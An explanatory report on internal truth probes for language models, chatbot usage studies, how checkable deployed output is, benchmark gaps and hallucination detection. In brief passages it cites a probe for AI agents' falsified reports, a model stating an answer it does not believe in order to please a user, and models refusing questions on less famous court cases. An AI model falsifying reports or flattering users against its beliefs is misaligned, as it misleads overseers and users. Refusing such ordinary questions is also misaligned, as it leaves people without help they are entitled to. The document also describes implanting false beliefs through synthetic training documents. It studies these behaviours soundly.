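# Measuring the factual accuracy of deployed language models: what internal probes can show and what they leave unchecked

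## What does it mean to measure a model's factual accuracy from the inside?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers usually measure how much by comparing its answers with answers known to be correct. In recent years they have also recorded the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the statement is true.

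Suppose a model processes the sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." A probe reads the model's internal activations and estimates a 2 percent chance that the sentence is true. Anyone with an atlas can confirm that the probe got it right. Later the same model advises a bakery owner to open a second shop before she has paid off the loan on the first. The probe will return a number for that advice too, because it returns one for any input, but nobody can look up whether the advice is right. If the second shop fails, the cause may be the advice, the rent or a bad winter, and she will never learn how waiting would have turned out.

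### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a long series of steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Vietnam" comes to reflect that the sentence is about Denver, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

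An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model common in this research, each activation has 8,192 entries, and no single entry needs to mean anything by itself. Each activation can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it, so any information the model computes about a whole sentence must be in the activations at or near the sentence's end.

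Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using only a brain scan to infer whether a person believes a claim. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes also draw heavily on the methods neuroscientists use to decode brain-imaging data. But a brain scan gives only a coarse picture. A researcher with the model's weights can read every activation exactly, although it is still hard to find out what the activations represent.

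### How to train a probe

The method starts with statements already known to be true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in with right and wrong countries, and labels each statement 1 for true or 0 for false. These labels are ground truth if they come from a source independent of the model being tested, such as an atlas.

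The researcher runs each statement through the model and records an activation, h. Which one to record is a matter of choice. Marks and Tegmark took the activation over the full stop at the end of the sentence, in layer 15 for one of their models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried several options on Llama-3.3-70B and settled on layer 33, averaging over the tokens of the statement. The probe itself is one line:

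p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of each entry times its weight. The offset b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so we can read p as the probability that the statement is true. For a toy activation with two entries, h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88.

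Training means adjusting w and b until p comes close to the labels. The penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so it is large for confident mistakes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) makes 1,000 such adjustments. It also subtracts the average activation beforehand and leaves out b, so the probe consists only of a direction. This is the truth direction, along which a linear probe separates true statements from false ones in activation space. Marks and Tegmark also tried a method that needs less computation, which subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones. They did so because the fitted w can tilt away from the direction of truth when the direction of some other property of the sentences is not perpendicular to it.

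The last step is to test the probe on statements left out of its training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* holds back 30 percent of each dataset, while Marks and Tegmark hold back 20 percent. Ying and colleagues split the data into fifths and use each fifth once as the test set. Testing on held-out statements guards against a probe that has only memorized its examples. But these statements usually come from the same template as the training statements, so a high score shows that the probe can handle new cities, not that it can handle a different kind of statement, such as one about a bakery loan.

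### How to score a probe

The standard metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a detector of falsehoods, false statements are the positive cases, and 1 − p can be used as the score.

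In an invented example, a detector gives three false statements scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and five true statements scores of 0.85, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The false statement has the higher score in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of a false and a true statement. The two exceptions pair the true statement at 0.85 with the false ones at 0.80 and 0.40. The AUROC is 13/15, or about 0.87. Halving all the scores would not change it, because it depends only on the ranking. A good AUROC therefore does not mean that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of falsehood.

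Anyone who wants to act on the scores has to choose a threshold, which determines the false positive rate (the share of true statements that the detector wrongly flags) and recall (the share of false statements that it catches). In the eight-statement example, allowing no false alarms requires a threshold above 0.85, and the detector then catches only one of the three false statements. If one false alarm among the five true statements is acceptable, the threshold can drop below 0.40, and the detector catches all three. Large systems need strict thresholds because a detector that checks a million true statements a day at a false positive rate of 1 percent raises 10,000 false alarms a day.

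A detector with a high AUROC can still have low recall when its false positive rate is fixed at a low level. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on a related problem, detecting falsified reports by AI agents. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of the neutral turns, and 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent.

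### Truth, belief, honesty and confidence

A probe for truth needs labels, and those labels determine what "true" means. Marks and Tegmark restrict the word to plain factual statements, so a question such as "What country is Paris in?" has no truth value under their definition. Ying and colleagues also include truths within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of conduct that people generally regard as ethical. In all these cases, the label depends on the statement and not on how the model judges it.

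A model's beliefs can be false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a false belief. They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in a world where cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and trained a model further on these documents. Then they looked for the belief in tasks that didn't ask about it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. In one transcript, a model trained this way acknowledges that 350°F is common advice but still chooses 450°F.

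Accuracy is agreement between what a model says or believes and how the world is. Honesty is agreement between what it says and what it believes. Suppose the correct oven temperature for a dish is 350°F, but the model believes it is 450°F. If a user asks for the temperature and the model answers 450°F, the answer is honest but wrong. If the user then insists on her grandmother's recipe and the model says 350°F to please her, while still believing 450°F, the statement is accurate but the model is dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures the two separately. It compares a model's statement under pressure with its belief to measure honesty, and compares the belief with ground truth to measure accuracy.

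People disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for a program, and working definitions differ in how much they require. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, so a model whose answers vary has no belief on that point. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, likewise say that a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if the fact were true. They add that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, since training can teach a model to say that it believes something.

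In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a degree between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They give a model 16 differently framed requests about the same case, infer the degree from some of the answers, and check whether that one number predicts the rest. They consider talk of belief useful to the extent that this prediction succeeds.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for an internal mark of truth or falsehood that the model uses to work out what to say. That use matters for probes because a classifier might extract information from an activation even if the information plays no part in the model's answer. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model may carry information in its internal states without believing anything about the matter.

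A model also has a confidence in each claim, which is the probability the model itself assigns to it. One common measure, described in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), asks the model whether a statement is correct, with A for yes and B for no, and divides the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B one of 0.2, its confidence is 0.75. A probe's p is also a probability, but it comes from a separate classifier trained on someone's labels. A model can be confident of a false claim. The model with the cake belief, for example, could be 99 percent confident of 450°F.

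### What a correlate is

Calling a probe's output a correlate of accuracy means that the two move together on the data where somebody measured both. They may not do so on other data, and a correlation can even reverse. On the statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text. When they inserted the word "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns the highest probability among countries to "France". Someone who had only the first dataset could have mistaken text probability for a decent truth detector.

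The same question applies to trained probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes checking them by training a second classifier on the wording of the statements alone, without access to activations. This classifier's score serves as a baseline, and a probe that scores only slightly higher may have picked up little more than phrasing.

There is some reason to expect probes to find a more robust signal than phrasing. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) note that true statements in training text may tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model that encodes which kind it is processing can then predict the next words better. They reproduced the effect in a single-layer toy model and found a matching pattern in full-sized models. This would explain why a truth signal exists, but it gives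 less reason to expect a reliable one for claims on which the training text had no settled answer.

### World models, deployment and coverage

The advice to the bakery owner depends on facts and on some picture of how customers, rents and lenders behave and how they would change if she opened a second shop. A world model is a model's internal picture of how things are and how they change, which its outputs draw on.

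Definitions of "world model" vary. The survey *World Models* (2026) stresses prediction and defines a world model by its capacity to capture how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the current state of things. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network contains a world model of the living room if some simple function can read a floor plan, with the robot's position marked on it, from the network's activations. They also require that no equally simple function can read the plan directly from the camera image, since otherwise the plan was already easy to extract before the network processed the image. A truth probe is a much narrower instrument because it tests one statement at a time, so a model could pass on every city in an atlas and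 still have a poor picture of how small businesses fail.

How much such a failure matters depends on what people ask. The deployment distribution is the mix of requests and contexts that a model receives in actual use, with their frequencies. It differs from the test distribution, which is the mix in the dataset the researchers used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) writes P for the first and Q for the second. Coverage is the share of the deployment distribution about which a measurement supports a conclusion. The two distributions can differ substantially even within one trade. Programming makes up all of the tasks in the SWE-bench tests, a family of benchmarks for coding agents, but only 53.1 percent of the real coding traffic that *Trace2Eval* (2026) classified. Even a perfect score on those tests would therefore cover at most about half of that traffic.

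When a measurement covers only a small share of a model's claims, the model's overall accuracy remains very uncertain. For example, a measurement might cover 30 percent of the claims a model makes in use and find 95 percent of those correct. With no information about the other 70 percent, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 28.5 percent, if all the rest are wrong, to 98.5 percent, if all the rest are right.

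Researchers train and test truth probes on claims with ground-truth labels, but much of what deployed models produce has no such labels. A probe still returns a number between 0 and 1 for these unlabeled outputs, but its test scores don't measure how often that number is right for them.

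## What are deployed models asked to do, and how much of it can be checked?

The share of a model's output that lacks labels depends on what people ask it to do. Most of the evidence on these requests comes from the companies that run the models, since they hold the conversations. They publish percentages but not the texts, so outsiders cannot re-sort the conversations into their own categories.

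### What people use the models for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80 percent of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. United Nations University's summary of the results, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives around 29 percent for practical guidance and 24 percent for each of the other two. Practical guidance includes personal advice, ideas and tutoring, and tutoring accounts for roughly a tenth of all messages. Computer programming accounts for only 4.2 percent. Over the period of the study, writing fell from 36 to 24 percent and information seeking rose from 14 to 24 percent.

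The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, according to a summary by Grounding Page. Five automated classifiers sorted them after a language model had filtered out private details. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT* lists the exclusions: users under 18, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and people who had not logged in. If people delete conversations about their health more often than conversations about spreadsheets, the published figures understate the share about health.

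OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. The series leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it likely underrepresents business and technical use. It also excludes users who have opted out of having their data used for training. The same three topics still lead in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), though multimedia, such as image generation, has risen to 7.8 percent of messages. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task when they are at work as when they are not. Six months after signing up, users have tried twice as many distinct tasks as in their first month, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

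Anthropic's model Claude has different users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and Claude then names the groups, so no employee has to read the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues applied it to a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans, leaving out business customers and everyone who uses the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Coding made up between 15 and 25 percent of conversations, both in this sample and in two public datasets. Web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10 percent of the sample. To test the system, they gave it 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94 percent in the right category.

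The company's later Economic Index reports include API traffic. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week in February, and The Decoder reports that coding made up 35 percent of use. Increasingly, that coding reaches Claude through the API, via the coding agent Claude Code. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) separates people's own conversations from API traffic and adds a classifier for what each conversation produced. To study agentic use, where a model works through many steps with tools, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

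Coding is about 4 percent of use in one company's data and 35 percent in another's, and the units also differ. OpenAI's Signals counts messages, Clio counts conversations, and the Claude Code analysis counts sessions. A session in which an agent writes code for three hours counts once, and so does a single message with a cooking question. Simply adding these figures up would therefore not give one deployment distribution.

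Outside researchers can study usage without the companies' data by asking users for their own records. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They recruited on Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work. Two thirds of the participants are men, many are students, and few hold office jobs. A model sorted the conversations into OpenAI's topics. The mix is close to OpenAI's global one, with slightly more information seeking and writing and less technical help. Personal use accounts for 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country.

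Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then grouped the conversations by similarity, without using OpenAI's categories. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0 percent) and Brazil (9.2 percent), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2 percent). OpenAI's categories hide such differences. For example, "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice, and the answers to these would be checked in different ways.

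The results also depend heavily on the source of the data. OpenAI's study found that 73 percent of conversations were unrelated to work by June 2025, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, found that most of 37,845 conversations from Australian users were related to work. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who shared them in return for free access to chatbots. Australians may differ from other users, but people who accept that offer probably do too. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used WildChat and two other public collections and warns that none of them is a probability sample of users.

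All of these studies describe requests, and counting requests doesn't show whether the answers were right. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state this limit for their own health data. Anthropic (2026) did include a measure of success in the January 2026 edition of its index, but it got this measure by asking Claude about the transcripts, so the model was evaluating its own work.

### Ways to get ground truth

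How much of this output anyone could check depends on the claims in the replies. A reader can use an atlas to confirm in seconds that Denver is in Colorado. Checking a tax rule or a drug interaction takes longer and requires a current source for the right country, but the answer is on record somewhere.

Checking other claims requires a computer. A reader can run a program, redo a sum, or give a formal proof to a proof checker, which verifies every step. These checks cover only what was run. A program that passes five tests may fail a sixth, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means what the user intended.

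Only an expert can check a good deal of everyday output. For example, no reference work lists whether a translated letter keeps the tone of the original, but a user can pay a competent translator to assess it. Forecasts can't be checked right away. The claim that a shop will break even within 18 months is inexpensive to check, but the checker has to wait 18 months to do it.

Only the user has the evidence for some claims. Checking "Your savings will cover the rent", for example, requires a bank statement. An auditor who reads the conversation can compare the reply with what the user wrote about her savings, but not with her actual balance. Details that only the user can confirm are common in personal conversations. In the donation study, one author read 100 conversations per country that a classifier had labelled as expressing feelings or reflections. Nearly all of them also contained a request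 that built on what the user had disclosed. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying.

Finally, some claims have no agreed standard to check them against, such as which of two wedding toasts is funnier or whether a promotion is worth the lost evenings. More money or time would not settle them. A claim about a contentious subject may still be checkable, though. Zu found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.30 million conversations, most of it requests to explain, draft or process something. An auditor could check many of those replies against a statute or an official form.

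A claim's class can change over time. An election forecast, for example, can be looked up once the result is known. The classes also overlap, because checking one sentence may require both a reference work and a private document. Whether a claim can be checked also depends on how long the audit has. An audit that must finish in a week can't check an 18-month forecast, though a slower one could.

The type of request is a poor predictor of how many factual claims the reply will contain. A limerick about a cat contains none, while a short story set in Lisbon in 1755 may contain several. A reply with a script that renames photos by date implies that a certain library has a certain function, that cameras store the date in a certain field, that the script leaves the originals alone, and that it can handle two photos taken in the same second. Running the script on a test folder would check most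 of these claims, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted the dates in local time. An agent working on a longer task also makes claims about its own actions, such as that it ran the tests and they passed. An auditor can check those against the log, if there is one.

### One answer split into ten claims

Suppose the bakery owner tells the model that she owes $60,000 at 7 percent interest and that a landlord has offered her a second shop. The model advises her to sign the lease now and gives its reasons. The reply below is invented and split into ten claims.

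| Claim in the reply | Route to ground truth | What a check would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Interest on a business loan is generally tax-deductible in the United States. | Look-up | Guidance from the tax authority |
| 2. The city requires a separate food permit for each shop. | Look-up | The city's rules |
| 3. A balance of $60,000 at 7 percent costs $4,200 a year in interest. | Calculation | A few seconds |
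| 4. Rent at 15 percent of sales is high for a bakery. | Expert judgement | An accountant who knows the trade |
| 5. Baking for both shops in the existing kitchen is practical. | Expert judgement | An experienced baker and a visit |
| 6. The second shop will break even within 18 months. | Outcome | 18 months, and only if she opens it |
| 7. The first shop will lose less than a tenth of its customers to the second. | Outcome | About a year of trading |
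| 8. The existing loan allows a second lease without the lender's consent. | Private facts | Her loan contract |
| 9. The first shop's profit can cover both rents for six months. | Private facts | Her accounts |
| 10. The extra income is worth the longer hours. | No agreed standard | Nothing would settle it |

An auditor who has never met her could check claims 1 to 3 in an afternoon, and claims 4 and 5 for a fee. But the advice depends much more on claims 6 and 9. A reply could be right about the tax rule, the permit and the interest and still ruin her. Even claim 3 is right about her loan only if she reported the balance and rate accurately.

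The recommendation to sign now is harder to check than most of the claims supporting it, because she can't both sign now and wait, then compare the results. A study of many similar bakeries could estimate which choice works out better on average, but that would be more useful to a lender than to her.

The figure of three out of ten is an illustration, not an estimate. A different reader could split the same reply into six claims or twenty, and the count also depends on how the reply is split when automated tools do the splitting and checking.

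The share of checkable claims also can't be read directly from usage categories, because some replies contain more claims than others. If 4 of 100 replies are code with 40 claims each and the other 96 have 5 claims each, code makes up 4 percent of the replies but 25 percent of the claims (160 of 640). None of the usage studies above counted the claims in the replies or sorted them by how someone could check them. Anthropic's classifier for outputs comes closer than a list of topics because it records what a conversation produced, but it doesn't list the claims. Without counting and sorting the claims, nobody can say what share of them can be checked in real use.

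### How benchmarks differ from use

A benchmark with automatic scoring needs an answer key, which favours questions with short, settled answers. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate knowledge. A model labelled each question by the kind of help it asked for. Looking up a fact accounted for as much as 60 percent of the benchmark questions, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real ones. Real users more often wanted general advice or help with a piece of writing. They also asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers because most of its questions are about atmospheric science. The difference in the kind of help requested remained when Liu and colleagues compared only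 the questions about atmospheric science, so the choice of topics does not explain it.

The study is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because it covers only one, whose questions a language model wrote from textbooks, and half of the real questions come from one French service. Its explanation probably applies more widely, however. Liu and colleagues considered building a benchmark directly from users' questions, but these are open-ended and depend on context, which makes reference answers hard to obtain at scale.

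Artificial test questions can also give a wrong idea of a system already in use. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, in which a language model can rewrite or expand a query before the search. More than 90 percent of model-generated questions needed this help, but only 27.8 percent of real queries did. Real users mostly typed short phrases such as "human anatomy", for which an ordinary search found the article.

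Comparing topics requires a list of them, and the list reflects whoever wrote it. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) derive the list from the model's activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For every benchmark question, they average each concept's activation over the question's tokens, then add up these averages across the benchmark. A concept's score is its total divided by the mean total of all concepts. A score of 3 means the concept's total is three times the average.

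For Llama-3.1-8B and ten benchmarks, most concepts scored low and a few scored very high, including discussions of English Premier League football. Another 314 concepts, about 1 percent, were missing, including some about law and some about the assistant's own role.

The method can find only gaps for which the autoencoder has a concept. It also analyzes the questions, so a concept can score well even if no question tests a claim about it. And it compares each concept with the average concept rather than with actual use, so it can't show whether more questions about football, for example, are needed. That would require frequencies from real conversations.

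A benchmark on the right topics can still have the wrong mix of easy and hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimate difficulty with a model from educational testing:

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability of the model − difficulty of the question)

Sun and colleagues use many models' results on 25 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. A model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. They rescale difficulty to run from 0 to 1, then measure how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly over the scale. The distance was 0.10 or more for 10 of the 25 benchmarks.

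This distance limits the error in a benchmark's estimate of the difference between two models. Suppose one model's lead over another changes by at most 0.5 per unit of difficulty. The lead on the benchmark can then differ from the lead on evenly spread questions by up to 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 3-point lead on the benchmark might therefore disappear or reverse on evenly spread questions.

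A benchmark can also miss improvements when its questions leave gaps in the difficulty scale. If it has five questions, at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, a model that improves only on questions between 0.45 and 0.85 gets the same score as before. Sun and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect an improvement that is no wider than the largest gap, however often someone repeats the benchmark. By adding three rewritten questions to a benchmark, they reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39 percent.

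Sun and colleagues default to an even spread of difficulty when nobody knows which difficulties matter, but real requests may not be evenly spread. Matching a benchmark to real use would require knowing how difficult real requests are. Sun and colleagues infer difficulty from how often models get a question right, and no one can compute that rate for the bakery owner's question without a correct answer to score against.

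## How well do internal signals find errors when the answers are known?

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate truth from a model's internal signals. These methods often do well on questions with known answers, though some need much more labelling or computing than others.

### Learning from statements, with and without labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the activations a model computes while it processes true and false statements. In the set-up described in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, rather than a single weighted sum. Azaria and Mitchell studied OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which each have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and compared activations from five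 of each model's 32 layers. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth so that it couldn't rely on clues specific to one topic. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), its accuracy was high, but the training data contained no negated statements, which later caused problems.

This approach needs someone to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a fact about logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe couldn't simply detect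 which word came last. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training makes this penalty as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet that condition, so a second term is added that is small only when one of the two probabilities is small. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

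Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent. Using the models' own output probabilities gave 67.2 percent. A probe with access to the labels reached 83.7 percent, 12.5 points more than the method achieved without them. The method also separates the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used an answer key to score both possibilities and kept the better score, though they describe a way to avoid needing the key in principle.

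Their most interesting result came from trying to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's activations thus still carried information about the right answer when its output had become less reliable. The other models mostly ignored the misleading questions, so the evidence comes from one model.

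Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses its truth direction. They added the direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model calls the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For LLaMA-2-13B, a direction computed from statements about cities scored 0.77 when it was the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, but only 0.13 when it was fitted with logistic regression, the training method described at the start. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two scores were almost equal (0.58 and 0.55).

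### Asking the model, or comparing its answers

A simpler method is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers they rated at 80 percent were right. The estimates improved when a model saw many of its own answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer before proposing one. These predictions were good, but the probabilities were less trustworthy on new kinds of task.

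Another method has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A second model puts answers that imply each other into one group, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and says Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A low value is weaker evidence, because a model that says Sydney ten times also has an entropy of 0.

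According to Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) in *Grounding Probes*, this method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a substitute that needs less. The method is to compute the semantic entropy for a set of training questions, sort the questions into high and low, and train a linear probe to predict the category from the model's activations. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model and can make its prediction before the model starts to answer. Training doesn't require an answer key, because the labels come from how much the model's answers to the same question differ. But this means the probe learns to detect uncertainty, so it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

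### A probe for long answers

A single score for a reply with dozens of claims wouldn't show which are false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. They looked for hallucinated entities, meaning made-up or incorrect names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, so they could label the specific tokens.

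They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and built a set ten times as large, LongFact++. Most of it consists of 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest asks for biographies, research summaries with references, and the background of landmark American court cases. The models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases, so those were of little use. Each prompt ends by asking for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent some.

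Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each reply and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail counted as an error if the search could not confirm it.

Obeso and colleagues measured how often this annotator was wrong. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with it on 84 percent of them. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent. In another test, they reworded Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The annotator caught 729 of them (80.6 percent) but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. They suspect that it does worse on real replies, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up. Replacing the annotator with a stronger model from the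 same company changed the probes' scores by only about 0.01, but the two models may well make the same mistakes. The scores below measure agreement with these imperfect labels, so label errors limit what they can show.

The linear probe has the same form as a truth probe, but its output is the probability that a token belongs to a hallucinated entity. It uses activations from about 95 percent of the way through the model's layers. The difficulty is in training it. If a reply says "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the whole phrase has the label "hallucinated", although nothing is wrong with "born in". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

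(1 − ω) × (penalty for every token) + ω × (penalty for the highest-scoring token in each entity)

Both use the logarithmic penalty for confident mistakes described earlier. For a hallucinated phrase of three tokens with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the token-by-token penalty is 3.00 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 5.41, mostly because of the two harmless tokens. The penalty for the highest score alone is 0.11. Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe can learn from every token, and gradually raises it to 1, so that one high score in the right place is enough. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest because ordinary words, which are far more numerous, would otherwise dominate the total penalty.

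Training the probe together with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers, improves detection but also changes what the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the setting Obeso and colleagues used for most experiments, a judge model preferred the altered model's replies to the original's in only 34 percent of comparisons. A more direct penalty on changes to the output removed this disadvantage and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

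The table below gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The last column is for the probe with adapters.

| Test set | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, probe with adapters | Recall at 10% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long factual replies) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
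| HealthBench (long medical replies) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data included no HealthBench or MATH questions, so the probes did more than memorize a style of prompt. The MATH result is surprising because the solutions contain no entities to check. Each solution received the score of its highest-scoring token and was labeled by whether its final answer was right. The HealthBench result shows that the probe can find doubtful names, doses and citations in medical replies, not that it can tell good medical advice from bad. On TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which gives clean labels but leaves out the borderline cases.

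Many errors also fall outside the method's scope. A false claim can combine a real scientist, a real academy and a real year, so that no single entity is made up. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational. Their annotator sometimes labelled the whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but inconsistently, and half of all labelled stretches were five tokens or shorter. They did not target mistakes in reasoning either. In the reply to the bakery owner, such a probe might flag the $4,200 in interest, but it would have no entity to score in the recommendation to sign the lease now.

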